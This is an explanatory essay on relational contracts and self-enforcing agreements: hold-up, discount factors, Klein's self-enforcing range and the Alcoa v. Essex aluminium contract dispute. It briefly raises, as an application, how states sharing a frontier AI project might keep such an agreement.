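# Self-enforcing agreements and the shocks that break them: relational contracts and shared frontier AI projects

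## What is a self-enforcing agreement, and why do parties rely on one?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that no party can gain by breaking, so no court, regulator or arbitrator has to enforce it. Each side keeps its word because the other would otherwise stop dealing with it, and years of further dealing are worth more than anything it could gain by cheating once. Economists developed the idea, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, to explain why firms honour promises that a court would struggle to enforce. Others have since applied it to employment, government debt and treaties.

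### A buyer and a supplier

A jam maker orders printed cartons every summer from the same printing firm (the firms and their figures are invented). A short letter gives only the quantity and the price. By habit, the printer uses decent board, and the jam maker pays on time and takes a few more or fewer cartons depending on the harvest. This is a *relational contract*, a wholly or partly unwritten agreement that the parties keep because they value future dealings with each other, not because a court enforces it.

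Either firm could cheat. The printer could use thinner board, which looks the same on delivery but buckles in the warehouse a month later. The jam maker could wait until its name is on the cartons, when no other customer would want them, and then refuse to pay more than half the price. Suppose the printer makes $100,000 a season from honest work for the jam maker, but could make $160,000 in one season by using the thin board. The extra $60,000 is its *one-time gain*, the amount a party gets by cheating now beyond its cooperative payoff for that period. If the two firms parted, the printer could make $70,000 a season from other work. That is its *outside option*, what it would get in each period if the relationship ended. So if cheating ends the relationship, the printer gains $60,000 once and loses $30,000 every season after that.

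Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much the printer cares about next year. Economists express this as a *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A printer with a factor close to 1 stays honest, while one that expects to go bankrupt soon has a factor close to 0 and takes the money.

Suppose the jam maker earns $150,000 a season with this printer and would earn $130,000 with the next best one. Together the two firms earn $250,000 inside the relationship and would earn $200,000 outside it. The $50,000 difference is the *joint surplus*, and it is all they stand to lose between them by falling out, as long as nobody else hears about the quarrel.

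The printer's other customers may well learn of the thin board too. If they do, some will leave or demand a discount, and its outside work might then bring in only $50,000 a season. Cheating would then cost the printer $50,000 a season, $30,000 from losing the jam maker and $20,000 from the damage to its reputation. Benjamin Klein, an economist who did much of the early work in this field, uses the term *private enforcement capital* for what a party loses if the relationship ends and its reputation suffers.

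If the printer buys a machine that cuts only the jam maker's odd carton size, it makes a *relationship-specific investment*, spending that loses much of its value if the relationship ends. This exposes the printer to *hold-up*, in which the jam maker can use a gap or flaw in the agreement to extract better terms from a partner who cannot easily leave. Hold-up often follows a *shock*, a sudden change in technology, prices or power that the agreement did not provide for. For example, the price of board might double, or a supermarket chain might offer the printer twice the work. The agreement will survive a shock that leaves it within what Klein calls the *self-enforcing range*, the set of outside conditions under which every party still prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it.

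When parties own something together, each has a *stake*, a claim on the project's assets, output or decisions that it may lose by cheating. For example, the firms might jointly fund a laboratory to develop a waterproof carton. If the printer leaves when the coating nearly works, to finish it alone with what it has learned or can seize, that is a *breakout*.

### Why written contracts leave gaps

Real firms often neither write all of this down nor sue each other when something goes wrong, though in principle the two firms could do both. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. One of the companies, a packaging manufacturer, was in the printer's position because cartons with a customer's design on them can't be salvaged. Its audit of a sample of its orders found that three quarters lacked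 either agreed terms or a binding contract in 1953, and 59.5% did in 1956. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to be free to cancel an order if they covered the seller's major expenses, although contract law would also make them pay the seller's lost profit. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers he asked had been in a contract dispute that went through trial. Fewer than one in twenty civil actions filed in federal district courts in fiscal 1961 concerned private contracts.

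Macaulay warned that his sample might be badly biased, since nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery. Klein and Leffler (1981) relied on the study in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* but called its evidence on non-legal sanctions "sketchy". But the reasons Macaulay's interviewees gave for their habits do not depend on the sample being typical, and later economists took up most of them.

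One reason parties rely on self-enforcing agreements is that detailed contracts are expensive to write and enforce. The parties have to anticipate each contingency and agree on what should happen, though most contingencies never arise. Macaulay heard of buyers and sellers exchanging letters about some remote possibility until the sale itself was at risk. Enforcement adds to the cost. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who had settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts entitled them to.

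Even a quick and cheap court can rule only on what someone can prove to it. Klein and Leffler mention the taste of a hamburger as something hard to prove. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) gives the example of a manager who finds a security guard asleep on the job. Both know what happened, but if no third party can verify it, the firm cannot make a legally enforceable payment depend on it. In the carton case, a laboratory could measure the thickness of the board, but it would be harder to prove whether the printer took care over the colours.

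Precise wording is also risky, because a partner can insist on it after the circumstances that made it sensible have changed. Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* interprets the case of General Motors and Fisher Body this way. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a cost-plus price, so that Fisher could safely build the capacity. In 1922 it asked Fisher to build new plants next to its assembly lines, which the contract had not foreseen, and Fisher resisted. General Motors had given up the right to buy elsewhere, so the clause that protected Fisher now gave it leverage. General Motors ended up paying half of the additional capital, while the pricing formula, designed to give Fisher a return on Fisher's own capital, stayed the same. Other economists dispute this reading, as Malcomson (2010) notes in *Relational Incentive Contracts*.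 The mechanism is plausible even if the reading is wrong, and some of Macaulay's businessmen had anticipated it. They liked a little vagueness because nobody could then hold them to the letter of the deal.

### Hold-up

Klein's simplest illustration of hold-up is a house that a tenant builds on land leased for a short term. Before building, the tenant can choose among many plots and landowners, so competition keeps the rent reasonable. Once the house is built, competition no longer protects the tenant, who can leave only by moving the house or abandoning it. When the lease runs out, the landowner can raise the rent to just below what moving or abandoning the house would cost. The landowner can do this without lying or breaking a promise, because the lease said nothing about the rent in later years.

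Klein and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a numerical example. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day for the services of a printing press. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase and installation, spread over its life, cost another $4,000 a day. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands. The first publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and push the price down to nearly $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by refusing. The owner thus has $2,000 a day at risk. Without the second publisher, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, which would then earn $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000 a day.

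The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper loses a great deal if it misses an edition, so the owner might allege a breakdown or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Even a threat to remove the press in open breach of contract is credible, because the newspaper would suffer the damage long before a court ruled. Klein and colleagues argue that hold-up wastes resources as well as transferring money between the parties. A publisher that fears it keeps standby presses it would not otherwise need, and owners invest less in equipment that ties them to one customer.

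Economists disagree about what sort of behaviour this is. Oliver Williamson, who also helped develop the theory, defined opportunism as self-interest "with guile". Klein thinks this definition is misleading. In his account, a hold-up requires only a contract that fails to cover some unexpected change and a partner whose reputation is worth less than the gain from the hold-up. Ronald Coase doubted that hold-ups mattered much, because the need for future business usually prevents them. Klein agrees that it usually does, but he doesn't think future business is always worth enough to outweigh the gain.

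### What makes honesty pay

Klein and colleagues argued in 1978 that a party will not cheat if it expects future profits from the relationship to be worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. They compared these profits to a bond that the party posts and forfeits if caught. The bond must be larger when violations take longer to detect or the relationship is expected to be shorter. They also saw a problem when both sides know which period will be the last. Cheating is profitable in that period, and because each side can foresee this, the period before effectively becomes the last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start. The problem does not arise if the relationship is open-ended, or if a firm has a good name that it can sell or use elsewhere.

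Two years later, *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) named the idea and stated it in general form. Under its rule, a party stops dealing if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Telser applied the rule to a buyer and a seller, and to groups of sellers deciding whether to collude or compete. In the chapter of the same title in Telser (1987), the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred. Nobody decides whether it was wilful or accidental or assesses damages, and the only remedy is to end the agreement.

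Klein and Leffler then asked what this requires of prices. They assumed that no government enforces contracts, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that every customer learns at once when a firm has sold shoddy goods to anyone. Even when news spreads this fast, firms will cheat if competition has driven the price down to cost. An honest firm then earns nothing above what it could earn elsewhere, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can profit from one season of cheating. Customers foresee this, so they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality that they can check before buying, and better goods disappear from the market.

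A firm has reason to stay honest when its price is far enough above the costs it could recover by closing down that its future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Rivals compete by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as signs and advertising. They do not eliminate the premium by cutting prices, because a firm that sold at cost would again have no reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler credit Adam Smith with an early version of this idea, since he attributed the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers to the precious materials entrusted to them.

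Macaulay's interviews only partly support this account. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appellate courts at the time was a dealer suing a manufacturer for cancelling its franchise. By then the relationship was over, and neither side had future business to protect. But the businessmen Macaulay interviewed also thought it wrong in itself to go back on a deal, whereas Klein and Leffler assume managers have no scruples. Real firms may therefore need a smaller premium than the managers in Klein and Leffler's model.

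### Gain, alternatives and reputation

The printer's $60,000, $70,000 and $20,000 have different sources. The $60,000 is the gain from cheating within the relationship, and it depends on how much the printer can skim before the jam maker notices. Testing the board on delivery may eliminate that gain without changing the other two figures. The $70,000 is what the printer would earn without the jam maker, for example if the jam maker retired, whether or not anyone cheats. A new customer in town raises it without making thin board harder to spot. The $20,000 is the cost of a damaged reputation, which the printer bears only if outsiders hear of the cheating and care about it.

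Malcomson distinguishes the last two by giving each party one payoff if a relationship ends after a breach and another if it ends for unrelated reasons. Much of the literature treats these payoffs as equal. Klein and Leffler, for instance, let a firm that has cheated enter a new industry on the same terms as an honest one. Klein and colleagues allow for harsher treatment among people who belong to the same church or country club, where the group can punish a cheat together. The difference matters because a party with a very good outside option may be able to leave openly, with notice, and keep its good name. Fear of a bad reputation restrains such a party only if outsiders regard leaving as a breach. Outsiders can also misjudge why a relationship ended, and Malcomson mentions that they may be wary of anyone whose past relationships ended for no apparent reason.

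### Where no court has power over the parties

Firms that rely on future business to enforce their agreements still operate under the law. Macaulay noticed that legal rights affected negotiations in which nobody mentioned them. Even Klein and Leffler, who assume that courts do not enforce contracts, assume a government that prevents theft. Between states, legal enforcement is weak or absent. Klein and Leffler quote Hobbes, who wrote that without some coercive power "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition", and Telser opens his 1987 chapter with Machiavelli's advice that a prince need not keep a promise once his reasons for making it no longer exist.

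States sometimes choose to submit to a third party. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* treats drafting a treaty as a choice between self-enforcement and outside coercion, and raises the possibility that too much coercion crowds out voluntary compliance. But a third party can help only if it can compel the state that wants to leave, and there may be no party able to compel a powerful state with a great deal to gain. If several states shared a project to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, their agreement would have to hold mainly because each member valued what it would lose by breaking it. It would also have to hold without the protection against theft that Klein and Leffler assume, since a member that leaves may take the technology with it.

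## When do future gains outweigh the gain from cheating?

In the simplest case, whether a party keeps a self-enforcing agreement depends on four numbers: what it earns in each period while both sides cooperate (*c*), its outside option (*u*), its one-time gain from cheating (*g*) and its discount factor (*d*). Suppose that its partner notices any cheating before the next period begins and then never deals with the cheater again.

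### The condition for one party

A party that cooperates forever earns *c* now, *c* next period, and so on. Next period's *c* is worth *d* × *c* today, the one after that *d*² × *c*, and the whole endless series adds up to *c*/(1 − *d*). A party that cheats earns *c* + *g* now and *u* in every later period, and those later payments are worth *d* × *u*/(1 − *d*) today. The party therefore keeps the agreement if

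*c*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *c* + *g* + *d* × *u*/(1 − *d*)

Subtracting *c* from both sides and rearranging gives a simpler condition:

*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*c* − *u*)

A party that cheats loses *c* − *u* in each later period. Multiplying this by *d*/(1 − *d*) gives the present value of these losses.

Suppose two parties, A and B, each earn 10 a period by cooperating and would earn 6 outside the agreement. Either could gain an extra 12 by cheating once, and both have a discount factor *d* of 0.8. Then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each party's future loss from cheating is 4 × (10 − 6) = 16. This exceeds 12, so the agreement holds. The longer calculation gives the same answer: cooperation is worth 50 to each party, while cheating is worth 22 now and 24 later, or 46 in all.

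The table shows how far each number can move for one party if the others stay where they are.

| | Starting value | The agreement breaks if it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option (*u*) | 6 | rises above 7 |
| One-time gain (*g*) | 12 | rises above 16 |
| Discount factor (*d*) | 0.8 | falls below 0.75 |
| Cooperative payoff (*c*) | 10 | falls below 9 |

The outside option *u* can rise only a little before the agreement breaks, because the party would receive it in every later period. A rise of 1 in *u* cuts the future loss by 4, so it weakens the agreement as much as a rise of 4 in *g*.

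Fahn and colleagues note that the discount factor reflects how stable the relationship is, as well as how patient the parties are. Suppose a party values next period's income at 0.9 of this period's, but sees a one in nine chance each period that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 8/9, or 0.8. If that chance rises above one in six, the factor falls below 0.75 and the agreement breaks, even though nobody has become less patient.

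Multiplying *c*, *u* and *g* by the same number does not change whether the agreement holds. If all three become ten times larger, each party could gain 120 by cheating but would lose 160. A shock breaks the agreement only by raising *g* or *u* enough relative to *c*. If a new technology doubles *c* and *u*, the future loss doubles to 32, and the agreement holds unless *g* rises above 32. Temporary growth can also break the agreement. If a one-year boom multiplies *g* by ten but leaves later values of *c* and *u* unchanged, each party could gain 120 by cheating and would lose only 16.

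Parties whose agreement fails the condition may still be able to keep a less demanding one. In Malcomson's basic model, a buyer and a supplier who cannot sustain the most profitable quality do best with a lower quality that only just satisfies the condition. Suppose the discount factor of A and B drops to 0.7. The future loss is then about 9.3, which is less than the gain of 12 from cheating, so they cannot keep the original agreement. But they could keep an agreement that pays each of them 8 a period and leaves only 4 to gain by cheating, because the future loss would be about 4.7.

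### Why the total matters more than the split

So far each party's own share of the proceeds has had to be large enough to make it cooperate, but this changes if the parties can pay each other. Suppose A earns 8 a period from cooperating and B earns 12, with everything else as before. A would cheat because it has only 4 × 2 = 8 to lose, while B would cooperate because it has 24 to lose. Now suppose B promises A a bonus of 1 at the end of every period in which A has cooperated. A then cooperates, because cheating would lose it this period's bonus and 3 in each later period, for a total of 1 + 4 × 3 = 13. B also cooperates and pays the bonus, because it would gain 13 by doing neither but lose 4 × 5 = 20.

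No court enforces the bonus. B pays it because the relationship is worth more to B than the money, and A cooperates because it expects B to pay. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, showed that such promises can support efficient trade between an employer and a worker. In his model, the employer keeps its promises to protect its reputation inside the firm rather than in the wider labour market.

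MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, worked out everything that such promises can achieve when a firm and a worker can both see how well the worker performs but a court cannot. The worker makes an effort if the bonus plus the discounted value of keeping the job is at least the cost of the effort. The firm pays the bonus if the discounted value of keeping the worker is at least as large as the bonus. The bonus cancels out when the two conditions are added, because a larger bonus strengthens the worker's incentive to perform and weakens the firm's incentive to pay by the same amount.

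The same cancellation works for A and B, who can both cheat. It leaves a single pooled condition:

A's one-time gain + B's one-time gain ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × joint surplus per period

The two gains from cheating total 24. The joint surplus is 20 − 12 = 8 a period, and four times that is 32, which exceeds 24, so the pooled condition holds whether the parties split their 20 equally or 8 to 12. Some set of payments will therefore make the agreement self-enforcing, provided each party also receives at least its outside option, but no set of payments will if the pooled condition fails. For the same reason, payments can sometimes keep an agreement self-enforcing after a shock to one side.

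In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) extended the analysis to cases where one party has private information or the other cannot observe its effort. He found that the best agreement can often keep the same simple terms in every period.

How the parties split the surplus still affects the kind of agreement they need. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, a worker who receives none of the surplus loses nothing by being dismissed, so the firm has to reward good work immediately, for instance with a bonus or piece rates. If the worker receives all of the surplus, they will perform just to keep the job, but the firm has nothing to lose by ending the relationship, so the worker can't rely on it to pay a bonus.

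MacLeod and Malcomson found that a bond, which the worker posts and forfeits to the firm on dismissal, does not reduce the surplus needed to sustain the agreement. With a bond, the worker loses more by shirking, but the firm gains exactly that much more by dismissing a worker who has done nothing wrong. The same problem can arise when one party's forfeited stake goes to its partner.

The surplus must also be positive. In a stable setting, at least one side must be strictly better off inside the relationship than outside it from the first period onwards. Klein and Leffler reached a similar conclusion about prices, but in their model the firm itself had to earn the premium, whereas under the pooled condition either party can earn it.

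All of this depends on the parties being able and willing to make the payments. Malcomson notes that pooling requires both to be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average income, not how much it varies. *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) studies two parties who both invest in a joint project and can both seize part of the output, but who cannot borrow to pay each other. When one party invests, the other has more to seize and so needs a larger share to keep to the agreement. There may then be no division of the output that provides this larger share and also repays the party that invested.

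Since the parties cannot settle this with a large upfront payment, the best agreement may have to change over time. At first, one party may consume nothing and invest more than is efficient in return for better terms later. The agreement then reaches a stable phase in which the joint surplus is as large as the risk of cheating allows. Thomas and Worrall (2014), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information*, found that risk-averse parties may never reach this phase. If they cannot sustain the most efficient arrangement, they may keep one party's investment low indefinitely, because this leaves the other less to seize and lets them share risk better.

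### Detection, punishment and the last period

The calculation for A and B assumes that the victim always notices cheating. If the victim might not notice, the cheater may keep both the gain and the partner. Malcomson accounts for this by dividing the gain from cheating by the probability of detection. If B would notice A's cheating only half the time, A's gain of 12 counts as 24, which is more than its future loss of 16. The agreement holds only if B would notice at least three-quarters of the time.

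Slow detection has a similar effect. If B always notices cheating but takes two periods, A can cheat twice before it loses anything. Its gains are then worth 12 + 9.6 = 21.6 today, while its future loss shrinks to 12.8. Unreliable evidence can also hurt honest parties, because a partner may end the relationship over cheating that never happened.

Detection alone won't deter a cheater who can easily find a new partner. MacLeod and Malcomson observe that a market lets the cheater escape part of the punishment by going elsewhere, but it also makes the victim's threat to leave more credible, because a victim who can go elsewhere loses less by leaving. If a new partner is immediately as good as the old one, *u* equals *c*, and the threat of separation doesn't deter cheating.

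Fahn and colleagues describe work by Ghosh and Ray on markets in which nobody can find out how a newcomer treated earlier partners. Ghosh and Ray argue that social norms can still deter cheating by making new relationships start small. A cheater must then go through the unproductive early stage again with a new partner, and that prospect keeps people honest in their existing relationships.

A known last period causes a different kind of failure, the backward unravelling that Klein and colleagues described. MacLeod and Malcomson avoid the problem by assuming that the firm and the worker live forever. For a more realistic answer, they point to Bull's work, in which workers can retire without the agreement unravelling if each generation learns enough from the previous one about how the firm has behaved. The firm then always has future workers to consider, even when it deals with someone in their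 last year.

People also cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. Experiments since the 1950s have found that players often cooperate early in a repeated game even when they know when it will end. Fahn and colleagues cite a well-known 1982 explanation by Kreps and others. If players think some partners may have different preferences from their own, it can be worth cooperating until shortly before the end.

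In an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004), which Malcomson discusses, buyers offered a payment and asked for a level of performance, and in some treatments nobody enforced the terms. Without enforcement, performance was much higher when the same people could deal with each other repeatedly than in one-off dealings, though still lower than with enforced contracts. It stayed above the minimum even in the final period and was higher when the partner had been more generous earlier, so some people evidently return a favour even when they have nothing more to gain. But Malcomson points out that an experiment lasting a few hours cannot show how long such goodwill would survive.

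### Bad agreements can also be self-enforcing

As *d* approaches 1, *d*/(1 − *d*) grows without limit, so almost any future loss eventually outweighs a one-time gain. This is the idea behind the *folk theorem* in game theory, which is about repeated dealings. If the parties are patient enough, any feasible agreement that leaves each of them better off than without cooperation can be self-enforcing.

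That includes very lopsided agreements. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 99. A would then keep an agreement that paid it 6.2 a period and B 13.8, because by cheating it would gain 12 but lose 0.2 a period forever, a loss worth 19.8. A and B might also never cooperate, however patient they are, because if each expects the other to cheat, neither gains by cooperating alone.

MacLeod and Malcomson found the same problem across a whole labour market. Workers can stay unemployed and jobs unfilled even though everyone knows of contracts that would benefit both sides. A worker who expects the firm to withhold the bonus won't make an effort, and a firm that expects no effort won't offer the job, so each belief is correct given the other.

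The parties cannot sustain an agreement that fails this condition, but they might not reach or keep one that meets it. For example, A and B cannot sustain the original agreement if their discount factor is below 0.75, and a higher factor only makes the agreement possible. According to Fahn and colleagues, economists who study relational contracts usually assume that the parties choose the agreement with the largest joint surplus, but the classic papers do not explain how the parties arrive at it.

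Malcomson shows why this matters in the dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body. Klein attributed the dispute to new plants that required too large an investment for the agreement to remain self-enforcing. In Malcomson's basic model, a worthwhile investment can make an agreement harder to keep only if it raises the supplier's running costs, makes its work harder to monitor or improves its outside option. A plant next to General Motors' assembly line would probably have cut transport costs and left Fisher further from other customers, so it should have made the agreement easier to keep. This is less clear if Fisher could hold back finished bodies to bargain for more money. Malcomson suggests that Fisher may instead have doubted whether General Motors would later adopt terms that repaid the investment. Such terms could have been self-enforcing, but so could others that were worse for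 Fisher.

### Would the victim really walk away?

In the A and B example, the victim and the cheater each lose 4 a period if the relationship ends. After cheating, A could offer to start again on the old terms, and both would gain if B accepted. But if A expects B to accept, A has nothing to lose by cheating, so the agreement is not self-enforcing.

MacLeod and Malcomson raised this objection themselves. Once they ruled out punishments that the parties would renegotiate, the only remaining outcomes were those in which either every worker had a job or every job was filled. Employment still produced a surplus, which the two sides could divide in any proportion.

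Levin offered a more direct reply: if the parties can pay each other, they can punish a cheat without separating. They continue to cooperate, but on terms that leave the cheat with no more than its outside option. Suppose A cheats, and B demands a single payment of 20 before they resume on the old terms. A's future in the relationship is worth 50, or 30 after the payment, and its future outside is also worth 30, so A has no reason to refuse. Paying 20 next period deters A exactly as much as separation would, because either one is a loss of 20 × 0.8 = 16 in today's terms. B has no reason to waive the payment, because it receives the money. But A must have 20 to pay, and in the setting that Thomas and Worrall studied, A might not be able to raise that much.

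A might also try to bargain the payment down. If the two bargain as equals and will separate unless they agree, they will each get half of the gains from resuming. Each then gets 10 a period again, and A pays nothing. Miller and Watson, whose work Fahn and colleagues review, model this kind of bargaining. They assume that the parties negotiate at the start of every period and never settle for terms when others would make both better off. A breach can still be punished, because what happens when negotiations fail may depend on who cheated before, which affects what each side can demand. But the available punishments are weaker, so the parties can sustain less cooperation. The joint surplus also depends on who has the bargaining power, unlike in MacLeod and Malcomson's model or Levin's.

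Economists have not settled which of these approaches is best. According to Fahn and colleagues, Pearce and Stacchetti object that Levin's approach assumes that, whatever happens, the parties will continue in a way they could not both improve on. Pearce and Stacchetti consider this a strong assumption that does not match how people think and act.

The objection is weakest when the victim can easily replace the cheater. A firm that can hire an equally good worker loses nothing by dismissing one who shirks, so it has no reason to offer a second chance. But being able to replace the worker easily also improves the firm's outside option. If B could earn 10 a period without A, its threat to leave would be fully credible, but B would also lose nothing by cheating A.

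## How much can conditions change before an agreement breaks?

The gain from cheating was fixed for A and B, but in a real agreement it usually changes with the market. A price that suits both sides when they sign will favour the buyer if the market price later rises and the seller if it falls, so either may gain far more by cheating than anyone expected. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, explained how large such a change must be before the agreement breaks. In his account, even firms that have dealt fairly for years will hold each other up if conditions change enough to make it profitable.

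### The two edges of the range

Klein starts from the idea that firms use courts and private enforcement together. Courts enforce the written terms, and firms keep to the unwritten understanding behind those terms for fear of losing the relationship and their good name. After an unforeseen change, the written terms may entitle one party to something that neither side intended. If that party insists on the written terms, a court will usually back it. But its partner will see this as a breach of their understanding, so the party loses the value of the relationship and its good name, which Klein calls private enforcement capital.

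Each party therefore compares its hold-up gain, which depends on outside conditions, with its private enforcement capital. For A or B, this capital would be the discounted future loss from ending the relationship plus the loss from a damaged reputation. The agreement is self-enforcing as long as neither party's hold-up gain exceeds its own private enforcement capital.

A change in the market price usually tempts only one party to hold up the other. That party's hold-up gain grows as the price moves further, and one edge of the range is the price at which the gain equals the party's capital. A price change in the opposite direction tempts the other party, whose capital determines the other edge.

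Klein discusses a contract between Alcoa, an aluminium producer, and Essex, which made aluminium wire. If the market price is above the contract price, Essex can gain by insisting on buying at the contract price, and if it is below, Alcoa can gain by insisting that Essex keep paying the contract price. Some invented figures show how the range works. Suppose each $1 of difference between the two prices is worth $1 million to the party that gains, and that Essex has $5 million of private enforcement capital and Alcoa has $8 million.

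| Market price compared with contract price | Who gains by insisting on the contract | Hold-up gain | Capital at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 below | Alcoa | $10 million | $8 million | Hold-up |
| $7 below | Alcoa | $7 million | $8 million | Agreement holds |
| $4 above | Essex | $4 million | $5 million | Agreement holds |
| $6 above | Essex | $6 million | $5 million | Hold-up |

The self-enforcing range therefore runs from $8 below the contract price to $5 above it. It extends further down because Alcoa has more to lose than Essex, so the price must fall further to tempt Alcoa to break the agreement than it must rise to tempt Essex.

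At a gap of $6, Essex could gain $6 million by insisting on the contract price, but it would also lose $5 million by doing so. Because it would come out only $1 million ahead, a side payment of about $1 million from Alcoa is enough to make Essex accept a fair adjustment of the price and keep the relationship. Essex may ask for more, since Alcoa would save $6 million, but it would not accept less than $1 million.

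The edges of the range work much like the exercise prices of options. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, the exercise price, and the holder uses it only if the market price has moved past that price. Essex in effect holds an option to buy metal at $5 above the contract price, because using its legal right costs it the contract price plus $5 million of capital, or $5 per unit. At a gap of $6, using this option would bring in $1 per unit, or $1 million in all. Alcoa's position is like an option to sell at $8 below the contract price.

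Volatility makes a hold-up more likely for the same reason that it makes options worth more. Suppose the two firms expect the gap to be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $4. The chance that it will fall outside the range is about 13%. If the standard deviation doubles to $8, the chance rises to about 42%, although neither firm has become less trustworthy. In Klein's view, firms know when they sign that there is some chance of a hold-up, and they choose terms that place the range around the conditions they think most likely.

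The illustration keeps each party's capital fixed while the price moves, but a real shock may change the capital too. If the same price rise led Essex to plan to leave the wire business, it would have less future trade to lose, and a smaller gap would tempt it.

The range also depends on a court enforcing the contract. Essex can profit from a high market price only because Alcoa has to deliver. If no court could make Alcoa deliver, a high price would instead tempt Alcoa to stop deliveries and sell the metal elsewhere, and a low price would tempt Essex to stop buying. With the same amounts of capital, the range would then run from $5 below the contract price to $8 above it, because Essex's capital would set the lower limit and Alcoa's the upper one.

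### Alcoa and Essex

The real contract led to a lawsuit, and the judge's findings show how far conditions had changed by then. Teitelbaum (1980) recounted in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* that Essex decided in 1966 to make more aluminium wire and wanted a reliable supply of cheap metal. In December 1967 it signed a contract to deliver alumina, the raw material, to Alcoa's works at Warrick, Indiana, where Alcoa would smelt it into aluminium. The contract ran until the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to the end of 1988.

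The price started at 15 cents a pound. Four cents of this was fixed, five cents moved with an index of construction costs, and three cents moved with Alcoa's hourly labour costs at Warrick. The remaining three cents moved with the government's Wholesale Price Index for industrial commodities, used as a proxy for Alcoa's other production costs. The price was capped at 65% of a published price for aluminium but had no floor. Alcoa had designed the formula with the help of the economist Alan Greenspan, and both firms checked how the indices had behaved in earlier years. Alcoa aimed for a profit of about 4 cents a pound, within a foreseeable range of roughly 1 to 7 cents.

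From 1973, higher oil prices and unexpected pollution control costs drove up what Alcoa paid for electricity, its main non-labour cost at Warrick. The Wholesale Price Index rose far more slowly.

| Year | Wholesale Price Index (1967 = 100) | Alcoa's non-labour cost per pound | Alcoa's profit per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102.5 | 4.4 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 1973 | 125.9 | 5.8 cents | 4.5 cents |
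| 1975 | 171.5 | 11.5 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 1977 | 195.1 | 17.8 cents | −4.7 cents |
| 1978 | 209.4 | 22.7 cents | −10.5 cents |

Alcoa lost $8.6 million on the contract in 1978. The market price of aluminium had risen even faster than Alcoa's costs. In June 1979 the metal cost Essex 36.35 cents a pound, including the alumina and its transport, and Essex was reselling some of it at just over 73 cents. It had resold millions of pounds. Alcoa delivered about 82 million pounds in 1978, and at that volume an advantage of 37 cents a pound would be worth roughly $30 million a year. Essex's reputation with one supplier was probably worth less than that.

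The two firms did try to adjust. In July 1975, the year Alcoa's profit first fell below the foreseeable range, its chief executive proposed to the president of Essex that they replace the index with terms more favourable to Alcoa. He later testified that Essex had agreed, while the president of Essex said he had only agreed to consider it. Teitelbaum found both men credible, so Alcoa had not proved that there was a new agreement. Essex did pay a temporary surcharge, which reduced Alcoa's loss by 1.4 cents a pound in 1976, 2 cents in 1977 and half a cent in 1978, or about $3 million in total. Essex gave up the least in 1978, when Alcoa's losses were largest. Klein's account would predict this, because Essex's gain from insisting on the contract had grown while its capital presumably had not. But a temporary surcharge might have shrunk anyway.

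Alcoa sued for a new price, and in June 1979 it told Essex it was cutting deliveries by 15%. On 7 April 1980 Teitelbaum ruled largely in Alcoa's favour. He found that both firms had mistakenly believed the index would track Alcoa's costs, and that Alcoa stood to lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract. He rewrote the price rather than cancel the contract, because cancelling it would have given Alcoa a windfall at current market prices and cost Essex its supply. Essex would pay the higher of the original formula price and a price that gave Alcoa a profit of 1 cent a pound, but never more than the contract's ceiling. He understood that Alcoa would still lose money at the ceiling price, though less than before.

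Teitelbaum also reasoned from a range, but he used the range of profits the parties had expected, from 1 to 7 cents. Klein's range depends on how much the firms have to lose, so an agreement can survive well outside the conditions they expected or break well within them. Alcoa's profit had already dropped below 1 cent in 1975, yet the two firms kept trading and agreed on a surcharge.

Whether Essex held up Alcoa depends on what the two firms had understood beyond the written terms. The chairman of Essex testified that he had no particular concern for Alcoa's well-being and sought only the best deal for Essex. Essex also argued that Alcoa had accepted the risk by agreeing to a ceiling without a floor. On that view, Essex was enforcing a good bargain, and Alcoa broke the deal when it cut deliveries. Teitelbaum replied that Essex had known the index was meant to protect Alcoa from foreseeable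 changes in its costs. Klein's reading requires some shared understanding of this kind that Essex could have violated.

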